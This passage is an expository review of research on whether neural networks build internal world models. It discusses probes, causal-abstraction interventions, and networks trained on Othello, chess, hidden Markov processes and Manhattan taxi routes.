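They scored the probes on new places using *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. For places around the world, scores ranged from 0.88 for the smallest model to 0.91 for the largest. Scores for places within New York City were much lower, at 0.22 to 0.36. A non-linear probe with 256 hidden units evidently recovered little information that the linear probe did not, since it raised the largest model's score on world places from 0.911 to only 0.926 and lowered its score on New York.

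Gurnee and Tegmark saw a version of Brooks's problem in their own result. The network might know only which country each place is in, and the probe could then add up

latitude ≈ Σₖ (latitude of country *k*) × (1 if the place is in country *k*, otherwise 0).

The layout of the countries might exist only in the probe's weights. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then had them predict the locations of places in that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence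 that the model had learned the features itself, and conceded that the model might instead encode membership of regions that cross national borders.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word appears with. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name. He also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places that share a name. The table gives his results for places that have an article vector, alongside results for Llama-2 and Pythia, a family of language models trained on less text than Llama-2.

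| What the probe reads | *R*² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

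Word associations alone predict location fairly well. The article vectors match Pythia on *R*², although their median error is twice as large and they had the advantage that the place each name referred to was already specified. A high *R*² also doesn't require locating places within a country. A predictor that always used the average coordinates of a place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing the continent's average position.

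But Llama-2 also contains some geography finer than country membership. After Barenholtz removed everything about country membership that a linear function could predict, a new probe could still order places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. It is less clear how much of the layout of the continents the network contains, because the probe learned that layout from the correct answers.

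### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Interventions are meant to settle such doubts by showing that the network uses the information the probe decodes. But an intervention also needs a mapping to determine which activations to change. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when that mapping is unrestricted.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm computes an intermediate value on the way to its answer. The researcher runs the algorithm on one input but swaps in the intermediate value from another input, then makes the equivalent swap in the network. This requires an *alignment map*, *φ*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, with one block representing the intermediate value. The researcher applies *φ*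 to the activations from both inputs, replaces the first input's block with the second's, applies *φ*⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations, and lets the network finish. The score is how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if *φ* can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

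- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps between values that real inputs produce. Roughly, the activations at each layer determine which input produced them, and some activations at that layer lead to each possible answer. *φ*⁻¹ can therefore send each mixture of two inputs to activations that produce the algorithm's answer. This makes the map a lookup table like the one for the clock. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not imply that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

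Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that researchers can learn maps that are nearly as uninformative. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm computes the order of the names as an intermediate value. With a flexible *φ*, they aligned this algorithm perfectly with Pythia models whose weights were still random. They also aligned it, less accurately, with trained models that were too small to have learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes a network that gets the answers right.

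The learned maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but scored low on sentences with names that were not in the maps' training data. A researcher who tested only familiar names would have missed this weakness.

The result limits what an intervention can prove about the corridor robot, which has to take different turns at two identical junctions. If a researcher edits the robot's activations and it takes the other turn, the edit may have changed its record of where it is. But if the map is flexible enough, the researcher may instead have found activations that happen to produce that turn.

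### Testing the replies

Allowing only simple maps solves part of the problem. The theorem does not apply to linear maps, and a linear probe can compute very little by itself. But Gurnee and Tegmark's probes still had 4,096 to 8,192 weights for each coordinate, enough to memorise a good deal. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also mislead in interventions, by linking causally unrelated features of a network so that together these features imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. A more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

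In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have represented these labels in advance, so a high score comes from the probe's own capacity. The probe is convincing only if it does much better on the real labels than on the random ones. The check is useful when the same words appear in training and testing. It would add little for the Llama-2 maps, because those probes already had to place new names. It also would not detect a model that is already in the input, since such a model would help the probe predict the real labels but not the random ones.

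Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows how much of a probe's score depends on training rather than on the input and the probe. A network with random weights scrambles its input but usually does not destroy it, so a probe may still recover information from it. This check quickly reveals the problem with Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, which also succeed on untrained networks. But it is too easy for language models to pass, because an untrained network does not encode which words go together. Word vectors are the tougher comparison because they do encode this.

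Li and colleagues add two conditions of their own, using the notation of their definition, in which *f₁* turns inputs into activations, *f₂* turns activations into outputs, and *g* is the probe. A world model is *learned* if no simple function of the input gives the same result as the probe, so that there is no simple *h* with

*h*(*x*) = *g*(*f₁*(*x*)) for every input *x*.

It is *emergent* if no simple function of the output does so, meaning there is no simple *h* with

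*h*(*f₂*(*z*)) = *g*(*z*) for all activations *z*.

The robots in the four-cell corridor can illustrate when a model is emergent and when it is learned. One robot encodes only whether it is to the left of the charging station, at it, or to the right of it. Its model is not emergent, because anyone who sees the wheel command can work out the robot's position relative to the station. The robot that encodes its exact cell does have an emergent model, because it goes right from both cell 1 and cell 2, so the wheel command doesn't show which of the two it is in. Whether the model is learned depends on the camera's input. If the wall had a white stripe that was longer in each successive cell, a weighted sum of the pixels would give the cell number, and the model would not count as learned.

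These conditions address the worry about inputs, and the spring's velocity fails the first of them. They are harder to apply to Llama-2. The words "Lake of the Ozarks" contain no coordinates, so the model must have learned the lake's location, or at least its associations, in training. Barenholtz found that a probe on Llama-2's own input vectors for the names scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, against 0.88 for both in a later layer. The later layers have made the geography easier to read, though he argues that richer word associations might account for much of the gain. Li and colleagues say that more work is needed before anyone can call this a learned world model. Researchers would also struggle to establish that no simple function exists, because they can only report that they tried to train one and failed.

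Some interventions don't need an elaborate mapping. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books, with a correlation of 0.77. They held it at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19". In all three of their examples, this could change the decade the model predicted. Because they changed only one number, the observer's mapping is unlikely to explain the effect. The experiment is good evidence that the unit affects dates in sentences of this kind, but it does not show that the model uses the whole timeline the probe recovered.

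### Is the choice of "simple" arbitrary?

All of these tests except editing a single unit depend on which functions the researcher counts as simple. Researchers usually choose linear functions, and this choice reflects what the network can use, not only what is convenient for the observer, because the network's own units compute weighted sums. If a weighted sum of the activations gives the robot's position, the next layer can compute the position in one step. But if recovering the position takes a ten-layer map, the rest of the network may have no way to use it.

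Training often produces encodings that are close to linear but rarely exactly so. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) offers a theory of how this happens. It finds that in realistic settings, the directions that encode a concept can become less aligned during training and seldom line up perfectly. Small recurrent networks that learn to repeat sequences of symbols can use clearly non-linear encodings. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a non-linear encoding of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. That same year, Sutter and colleagues cited several papers as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Both can be true, because a network may encode a concept without anyone having shown that the encoding affects its output.

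A researcher who insists on a linear probe can still choose how to describe the world. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returns to Gurnee and Tegmark's release dates and makes linear predictions from Llama-2's activations, but the targets are flexible curves fitted to the dates, built from pieces that join at 280 points. In a network trained on the board game Othello, researchers first reported a non-linear encoding of the board, and others later found a linear one.

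What counts as "simple" is therefore partly a matter of judgement, but a single cut-off may not be necessary. Sutter and colleagues followed a Pythia model with 410 million parameters through its training. An eight-layer *φ* scored almost perfectly at every stage, even when the weights were random. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only once training was complete, roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues therefore leaned towards the view that the encoding is linear, but they could not justify it formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. Even so, they used the same kinds of map throughout, so the simpler maps' improvement came from changes in the network.

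## Game boards and hidden states inside sequence models

Board games are a good place to look for a world model that nobody designed. The world is small, researchers know its exact state after every move, and a list of moves does not include a picture of the board. In the most thorough study of this kind, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on Othello. Three of them, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, wrote the 2025 definition of world models that relies on simple probes.

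### The Othello network

Othello is played on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Two players take turns placing discs, one playing black and the other white. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in one game, so the list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied but not the colours of the discs on them.

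The network was a small version of GPT, with eight layers that each output 512 activations per move. It received a game as a list of tiles, such as E3 or F4, and learned only to predict the next one. Nothing in its design indicated that C4 is next to B4, so the 60 playable tiles were like unrelated words. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves, and another on most of a set of about 140,000 championship games between people.

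On new games, the top prediction of the network with synthetic training was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%. Some test boards may have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the network never received boards as input, and its training had not included those move sequences.

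Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the activations. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes did better, but their error never fell below 20%, even on the synthetic network, and they did nearly as well on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had an error of only 1.7% on the synthetic network, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the random one. Their best error on the championship network was 9.4%. Adding the hidden layer hardly helped on the random network, so the probes were probably not computing the board state themselves.

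The next step was to change the board inside the network. Suppose tile E6 holds a white disc, and a researcher wants the activations *x* to encode a black one. Let *L* be the probe's error when measured against the desired board. The researcher repeatedly makes a small change to the activations that reduces this error,

*x* ← *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *α* sets the size of the step. The list of moves stays the same. Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit at several successive layers. In one of their examples, the layer right after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour.

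If the network uses this internal board, its predictions should now be legal moves in the edited position. Li and colleagues took the network's top predictions, as many as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves they missed. Over 1,000 test cases, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

They also tested 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the network could not have memorised what to do on these boards, and a probe that had only found activations that happened to trigger certain moves would have been unlikely to work on them. The probe was non-linear, however, so the previous section's worry about flexible maps still partly applied.

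### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they labelled tiles as black, white or empty. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or to the opponent, and the current player changes with every move. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy, up from about 75% with the original labels.

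A little algebra explains the failure. For a tile with a disc on it, let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, the colour of the disc is

*c* = *m* × *p*.

No weighted sum of *m* and *p*, even with a constant added, always has the same sign as this product. A sum *am* + *bp* + *k* would have to be positive when both are 1 and when both are −1, and adding those two cases gives 2*k* > 0. It would have to be negative in the other two cases, which add up to 2*k* < 0. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why Li and colleagues' non-linear probes succeeded. Linear probes could still detect empty tiles. A probe that gets every empty tile right and guesses the colour of the rest should score roughly 76%, close to the linear probes' actual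 score.

The new labels also made editing much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added a single fixed direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the older method's 0.12. Erasing a disc in the same way reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Because these edits use linear maps, there is much less reason to suspect that the probe, not the network, computed the board state.

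Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's, even though black and white seem the natural categories to somebody looking at a board. They also give an example in which neither description is clearly right. If a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, one of its units might hold the square of the distance between them. That unit encodes distance non-linearly, but it is a linear encoding of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

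The relabelling gives each side of the dispute with Brooks some support. A person chose the vocabulary, and the first choice led to the mistaken conclusion that the board had no simple linear form. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a model. But if the representation existed only in the observer's mapping, one would expect the two vocabularies to work equally well, and they did not. Evidence that did not depend on the probes also supported the second vocabulary. Some of the network's attention heads, the parts that collect information from earlier moves, drew only on the current player's moves, and others only on the opponent's.

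The network's representation of the board explains only part of how it predicts moves. Late in a game, the network often computes the right moves at an earlier layer than the full board, so it may also use rules of thumb that need only part of the position.

It is also unclear whether the network has a dynamics model. Nanda and colleagues found that its activations encode which discs the latest move flipped, and that removing this signal for a tile changes the predictions roughly as it should. Applying these flips to the old board would give the new one. But the network receives the whole list of moves for each prediction and has only eight layers, so it cannot update the board one move at a time through a 60-move game. The edits show that the encoded board affects the predicted moves, but they do not test whether the network can compute the next board's encoding from an encoded board and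 a move.

### Seven more networks and a chess player

The original Othello results came from one network architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Mistral and Llama-2. When trained on the full synthetic dataset, all of them predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to predict two moves in a row, the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on language often made the results worse, especially when the models had few games to learn from.

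Yuan and Søgaard compared the networks with each other instead of probing for tile colours or editing the board. They learned a linear map from one network's activations to another's and measured how closely the results matched. The similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work provided.

The similarity between these networks seems to be weak evidence that they share a model of the board. The networks compared had trained on only 20,000 games. When trained on that many synthetic games, the same networks made illegal predictions 27% to 38% of the time, so what they shared did not reliably track the position. Their activations might also be similar just because they processed the same moves. The replication shows that many kinds of network can learn to play legally, but it adds little to the evidence that they do so with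 an internal board.

Chess is a better test of whether the Othello result generalises, because the rules are more complicated and the games can come from real players. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that linear edits had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on championship games. Karvonen suspected that the dataset was too small, so he trained networks to predict the next character in 16 million human chess games written in standard notation. The larger, 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

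Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as one of 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Like Nanda and colleagues, he treated the two players' turns separately. The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the trained network and 74.7% in a network with random weights, where a probe can do fairly well because so many squares are empty or rarely change.

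To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and removed it from the activations, leaving the written game unchanged. He then checked the network's next moves against a board without that piece. Only 40.5% were legal without the edit, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92%. The effect is clearly causal, but less clean than in Othello. In one example, deleting a pawn also made the encoding of the other pawns less distinct.

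Human games also carry information about the players' skill, which a diagram of the board doesn't show. Strong and weak players often make different moves in the same position, so a network can predict moves better if it estimates how good the players are. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players with Elo chess ratings below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network and 69.3% on the network with random weights.

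Karvonen then subtracted the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games, and added the difference to the network's activations while it played against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. From the normal starting position, this raised its win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting the same difference reduced it to 11.9%. Adding the difference helped more when each game began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves resembled weak players' games, so the network predicted more weak moves. The network therefore seems to represent the players' skill as well as the board.

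### Probabilities over hidden states

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, but nobody can deduce a player's rating with certainty from 30 moves. When the state is uncertain, an ideal predictor assigns a probability to each possible state and revises the probabilities after each observation. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) calls this set of probabilities a *belief state* and looks for it inside small transformers.

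One of their examples is a process that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this cycle forever. Its hidden state is its place in the cycle: *S₀* when it is about to print the 0, *S₁* when it is about to print the fixed 1, and *S_R* when it is about to print the random digit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first digit is a 1. The process cannot have been in *S₀*, which always prints 0. If it was in *S₁*, it was certain to print 1 and is now in *S_R*, which contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 to the probability of *S_R*. If it was in *S_R*, it had a 1/2 chance of printing 1 and is now in *S₀*, which contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 to the probability of *S₀*. These contributions add up to 1/2, the probability of seeing a 1. Dividing each by this total gives the new belief state: 1/3 for *S₀*, 0 for *S₁* and 2/3 for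 *S_R*.

In general, let *η* be the row of current probabilities and *T*⁽*ˣ*⁾ a table of the chances of printing *x* while moving from each state to each other state. The update after seeing *x* is

*η′* = *ηT*⁽*ˣ*⁾ / (*ηT*⁽*ˣ*⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones that adds up the entries. The next table continues the example for two more digits.

| Digits seen | *S₀* | *S₁* | *S_R* | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
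|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first and third rows have the same prediction for the next digit but different belief states, which lead to different predictions one step later. If the next digit is a 1, an observer who had seen nothing before it should assign a probability of 1/3 to another 1, while one who had already seen 1, 0 should assign 1/2. A network that kept only its prediction for the next digit could not make these later predictions correctly.

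Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on the output of two other hidden processes. The first, Mess3, has three states and outputs the letters A, B and C. A belief state gives a probability for each of the three states. Because these probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for Mess3 the possible points form a fractal. A linear map from the network's last layer reproduced the fractal closely. The fractal emerged gradually in training, and it collapsed to a single point when Shai and colleagues paired the activations with the wrong belief states.

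The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that in Mess3 a linear function can convert the probabilities of the next letter into the belief state. Any network that predicts the next letter well must therefore output something equivalent to the belief state. By the 2025 definition, this model is not emergent, because a simple function of the output gives the same result as the probe.

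The second process is a better test because many of its 36 possible belief states give the same prediction for the next digit. It has five hidden states and repeatedly generates two random binary digits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. In the trained network, the distances between the encodings of belief states closely matched the distances between the belief states themselves (*R*² = 0.95). Differences in next-digit predictions explained the distances between encodings much less well (*R*² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next digit. Shai and colleagues found this pattern only when they combined the activations from all the layers, because no single layer contained all of it.

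They acknowledge that they did not test whether the network has a mechanism for carrying out the update rule, so the evidence, as in Othello, is for a state model. Their theory also suggests why an Othello network would encode the board. When both players can see everything, the position determines the probabilities of all future moves, so it serves as the belief state. With human players, those probabilities also depend on skill, which fits Karvonen's findings in chess.

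### Why predicting the next item should produce state

Part of the explanation is that good prediction requires this information. Two histories may lead to the same prediction for the next item but different predictions for later ones, as in the table. A *recurrent* network, which keeps a running memory and cannot reread its input, must store the difference to predict as well as possible. Shai and colleagues admit that the implication for transformers is much less obvious, because a transformer can look back at all the earlier items.

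The argument also doesn't explain why the information should be easy to read. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second of their processes perfectly, yet a linear map cannot recover the belief states from it. So good prediction does not require the simple encodings that researchers find, which are a product of how networks learn.

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proposes that the cause is a bias towards simple functions. In its theory, a world has *d* hidden variables, each equal to 1 or −1, and a fixed rule turns them into the data that a network receives. Any function of these variables can be written as a weighted sum of products of them. A function counts as simpler if it has a lower *degree*, which is the number of variables in the product that has the most. For example, as functions of *m* and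 *p*, "mine or yours" has degree 1 and the colour *m* × *p* has degree 2.

A network can solve a task directly from the data, or it can first compute a representation and then solve the task from that. Zhang and colleagues add up the degrees of all the parts to get the cost of each approach. With a single task, the direct approach never costs more, so a bias towards simplicity gives the network no reason to form a representation. With many tasks, the network pays for the representation once and uses it every time. The total saving is at least

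(the sum of the reductions in degree over all the tasks) − *d*².

If there are three hidden variables and the representation makes every task two degrees simpler, five tasks are enough, because 5 × 2 is more than 3². Zhang and colleagues treat next-word prediction as a very large number of tasks, since each context is a different problem.

This explains why a network would form some shared representation, but not why it would match the real hidden variables. In fact, if the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions, every one-to-one scrambling of the variables is equally cheap on average. The result changes when simpler tasks are even slightly more common. The cheapest representation then consists of the true hidden variables, except that their order may differ and some may have their signs reversed. The proof depends on several assumptions:

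- Every hidden variable has two values, and every combination of values can occur.
- The data determine the hidden variables exactly, and the hidden variables determine the data.
- Training finds the solution with the lowest total degree among those that solve every task.
- The tasks favour functions that are simple in terms of the hidden variables, and a small share of them have degree 1.
- The number of tasks grows without limit.
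- The network's own building blocks do not change which functions count as simple.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that computers store everything as bits. They also show that the last assumption matters, because with an unsuitable architecture the simplest representation can be scrambled. In a small experiment, they trained two versions of a transformer to predict the motion of objects, one of which had some units replaced with ones better suited to polynomials. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the modified one made smaller errors with new speeds and sizes.

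The second assumption, applied strictly, rules out the experiments in this section. Different orders of moves can lead to the same Othello board, so the board does not determine the data. In Shai and colleagues' processes, the data often leave the hidden state uncertain, which is why belief states are necessary. The theorem explains the pressure on a network better than it predicts what any particular network will do. It does fit the Othello relabelling well. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the current player's, so describing the board by colour would add a factor of *p* to every disc in every rule. A bias towards low degree would therefore favour labelling discs "mine" and "yours".

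### From small networks to large language models

The Othello and chess networks contain state that simple probes can read and that affects their predictions. But these networks were small, and each learned a single closed world with fixed rules and a complete record of events. Language models learn from text about a world whose states nobody can list, and the maps found in Llama-2 illustrate how hard it is to separate geography from word associations in such models.

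Balcells and colleagues tested large language models on closed worlds. They prompted six open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so these were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The models received no further training and had to infer each process from the prompt. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off.

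After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief states with best *R*² values between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Balcells and colleagues also edited the part of the activations that the probes had identified. The models predicted about as well as without an edit when given the appropriate belief state, but much worse when given an unrelated one. This extends the belief-state results from four-layer networks to models with billions of parameters and includes the causal test that Shai and colleagues had not done.

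Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well. Even so, the output of the Qwen model they studied most closely was typically only as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Its middle layers contained better information than its output reflected. On several processes, the smallest Gemma model did no better than a predictor that uses only the last letter. A model could achieve this accuracy with rules about recent letters, which is a reason for caution, though such rules alone would not easily explain the effects of the edits.

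The processes were also nothing like ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more realistic test. A hidden process with eight states influenced the text that a "teacher" language model wrote, and a "student" model was trained on that text. A linear map could recover the belief states from the student's activations. But *R*² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model whose training text contained each of the eight states just as often. After enough words in one state, a model can recognise that state from the text alone, so only the 0.08 difference is evidence that the student had learned how the states follow one another.

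## Whether a network's behaviour fits one consistent world

A network can encode the right state and still act inconsistently. Vafa and colleagues designed their 2024 behavioural test to detect such inconsistency in worlds such as street maps and board games.

A network can do almost perfectly on the obvious test of its outputs, whether each predicted move is legal, with no information about the state. A network that allowed exactly the legal moves after every sequence would have recovered the whole world. Vafa and colleagues show how little a near-perfect score requires by imagining a Connect-4 variant in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

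### Two routes to the same corner

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a late-1950s result about formal languages, suggests a better test. Two sequences that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations. If they lead to different states, some continuation must be possible after only one of them, though it may be many steps long.

Suppose a town has six intersections. Intersections 1, 2 and 3 lie from west to east along the northern street, and 4, 5 and 6 are directly south of them. Every street is one-way, either east (E) or south (S), and all routes start at 1.

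The routes ES and SE both end at 5, so a network should allow the same continuations after each. Vafa and colleagues measure this with a score they call *compression*. A network that memorised routes might always continue east after ES and always stop after SE. It would never make an illegal turn, but it would score 0 on this pair because it treats one intersection as two places.

Their other measure, *distinction*, uses pairs of different states. A car can go east or south from both 1 and 2, so no single turn separates them. But only a car at 1 can go EE, ESE or SEE. These three are the shortest continuations that separate the two intersections, meaning that each would work from both without its last turn.

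Another network might track its position along the top street but lose it after turning south, and from then on always allow another turn east. It allows the correct turns at five of the six intersections. It correctly allows EE from 1 and not from 2, but it allows ESE and SEE from both. Its *recall* is 1/3, because it reproduces one of the three true differences between 1 and 2. Its *precision* is 1, because the only difference it shows is real.

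Real networks give every turn some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as allowed if its probability was above 1%. They estimated the scores from samples because a real map has too many continuations to check them all.

### Manhattan from turn-by-turn directions

The test was applied to networks trained on routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from the shortest routes between places where taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. A second learned from routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic. A third learned from random wandering.

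The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly all their next turns were legal, and the first network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. The table shows their results on the new measures, and their results when Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random wandering |
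|---|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (precision / recall) | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The distinction scores are a somewhat unfair test of the first two networks. Training on efficient routes rewards a network for giving wasteful turns almost no probability, which lowers its recall even if its map is perfect. The detour results are stronger evidence of a flawed map, because they depend only on whether the network completes a legal route.

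Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the third network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when the network made a turn that did not exist. Some of the streets on this map ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and others would have needed flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random. However, the method treats every impossible turn as an error in the network's map of the streets, and a network that represented the streets correctly but lost track of its position would also make impossible turns.

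The Othello results showed a similar contrast. The network trained on synthetic games, whose board representation the previous section described, scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. That score is partly defensible, because the order of moves may carry information about the players that a good predictor of human moves should use. But when random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's own moves, the championship network completed only 5% of its games legally, compared with 97% for the synthetic one.

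The successful networks had more training data, and their data was more varied. Variety probably matters more than quantity, at least for the taxi networks. The network trained on routes with traffic had about ten times as many examples as the one trained on plain shortest routes, but it handled detours no better.

### What a network treats as the same in a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a trained network falls back on when it has to learn something new from very little data. They call their method an *inductive bias probe*, though it does not read activations. In the six-intersection town, it would work as follows:

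1. Give each intersection a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network a little further on the labels of a few routes, for example that ES has the label 1.
3. Ask for the labels of other routes, such as SE.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the answers across all the repetitions.

If the network treats routes ES and SE as leading to the same place, it should give the same answer for both every time. It should often give different answers for routes to different places. The scores run from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1.

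One of the test worlds was a line of up to five positions, much like the corridor robot's world. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. But when tested on whether it gave the same answer to routes with the same endpoint, a transformer scored 0.48, while an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78. On Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70, about the same as an identical untrained network (0.71). The trained network was also worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart.

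The networks tended to confuse states that allow the same next moves. On the five-position line, the three middle positions all allow a step in either direction. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network further to output the whole board, it often produced boards with some discs wrong but the same legal moves as the true board.

This result is compatible with the synthetic Othello network's excellent Myhill-Nerode scores. The networks were not identical and, more simply, a network's activations can encode both the board and the order of the moves, so a hundred labelled examples may not be enough to favour the board. A poor score therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a state model, but it does suggest that further training won't build on any such model. Networks with better scores also learned new tasks about the board more easily, such as working out which colour had more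 discs.

### Orbits without gravity

For the best-known result in the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits. According to Newton, this force is proportional to *m₁m₂*/*r*², where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them.

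The network predicted the forces poorly. After training it on the forces in thousands more systems, the researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit its answers. The program found a different formula for each sample of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same data, so the task was feasible.

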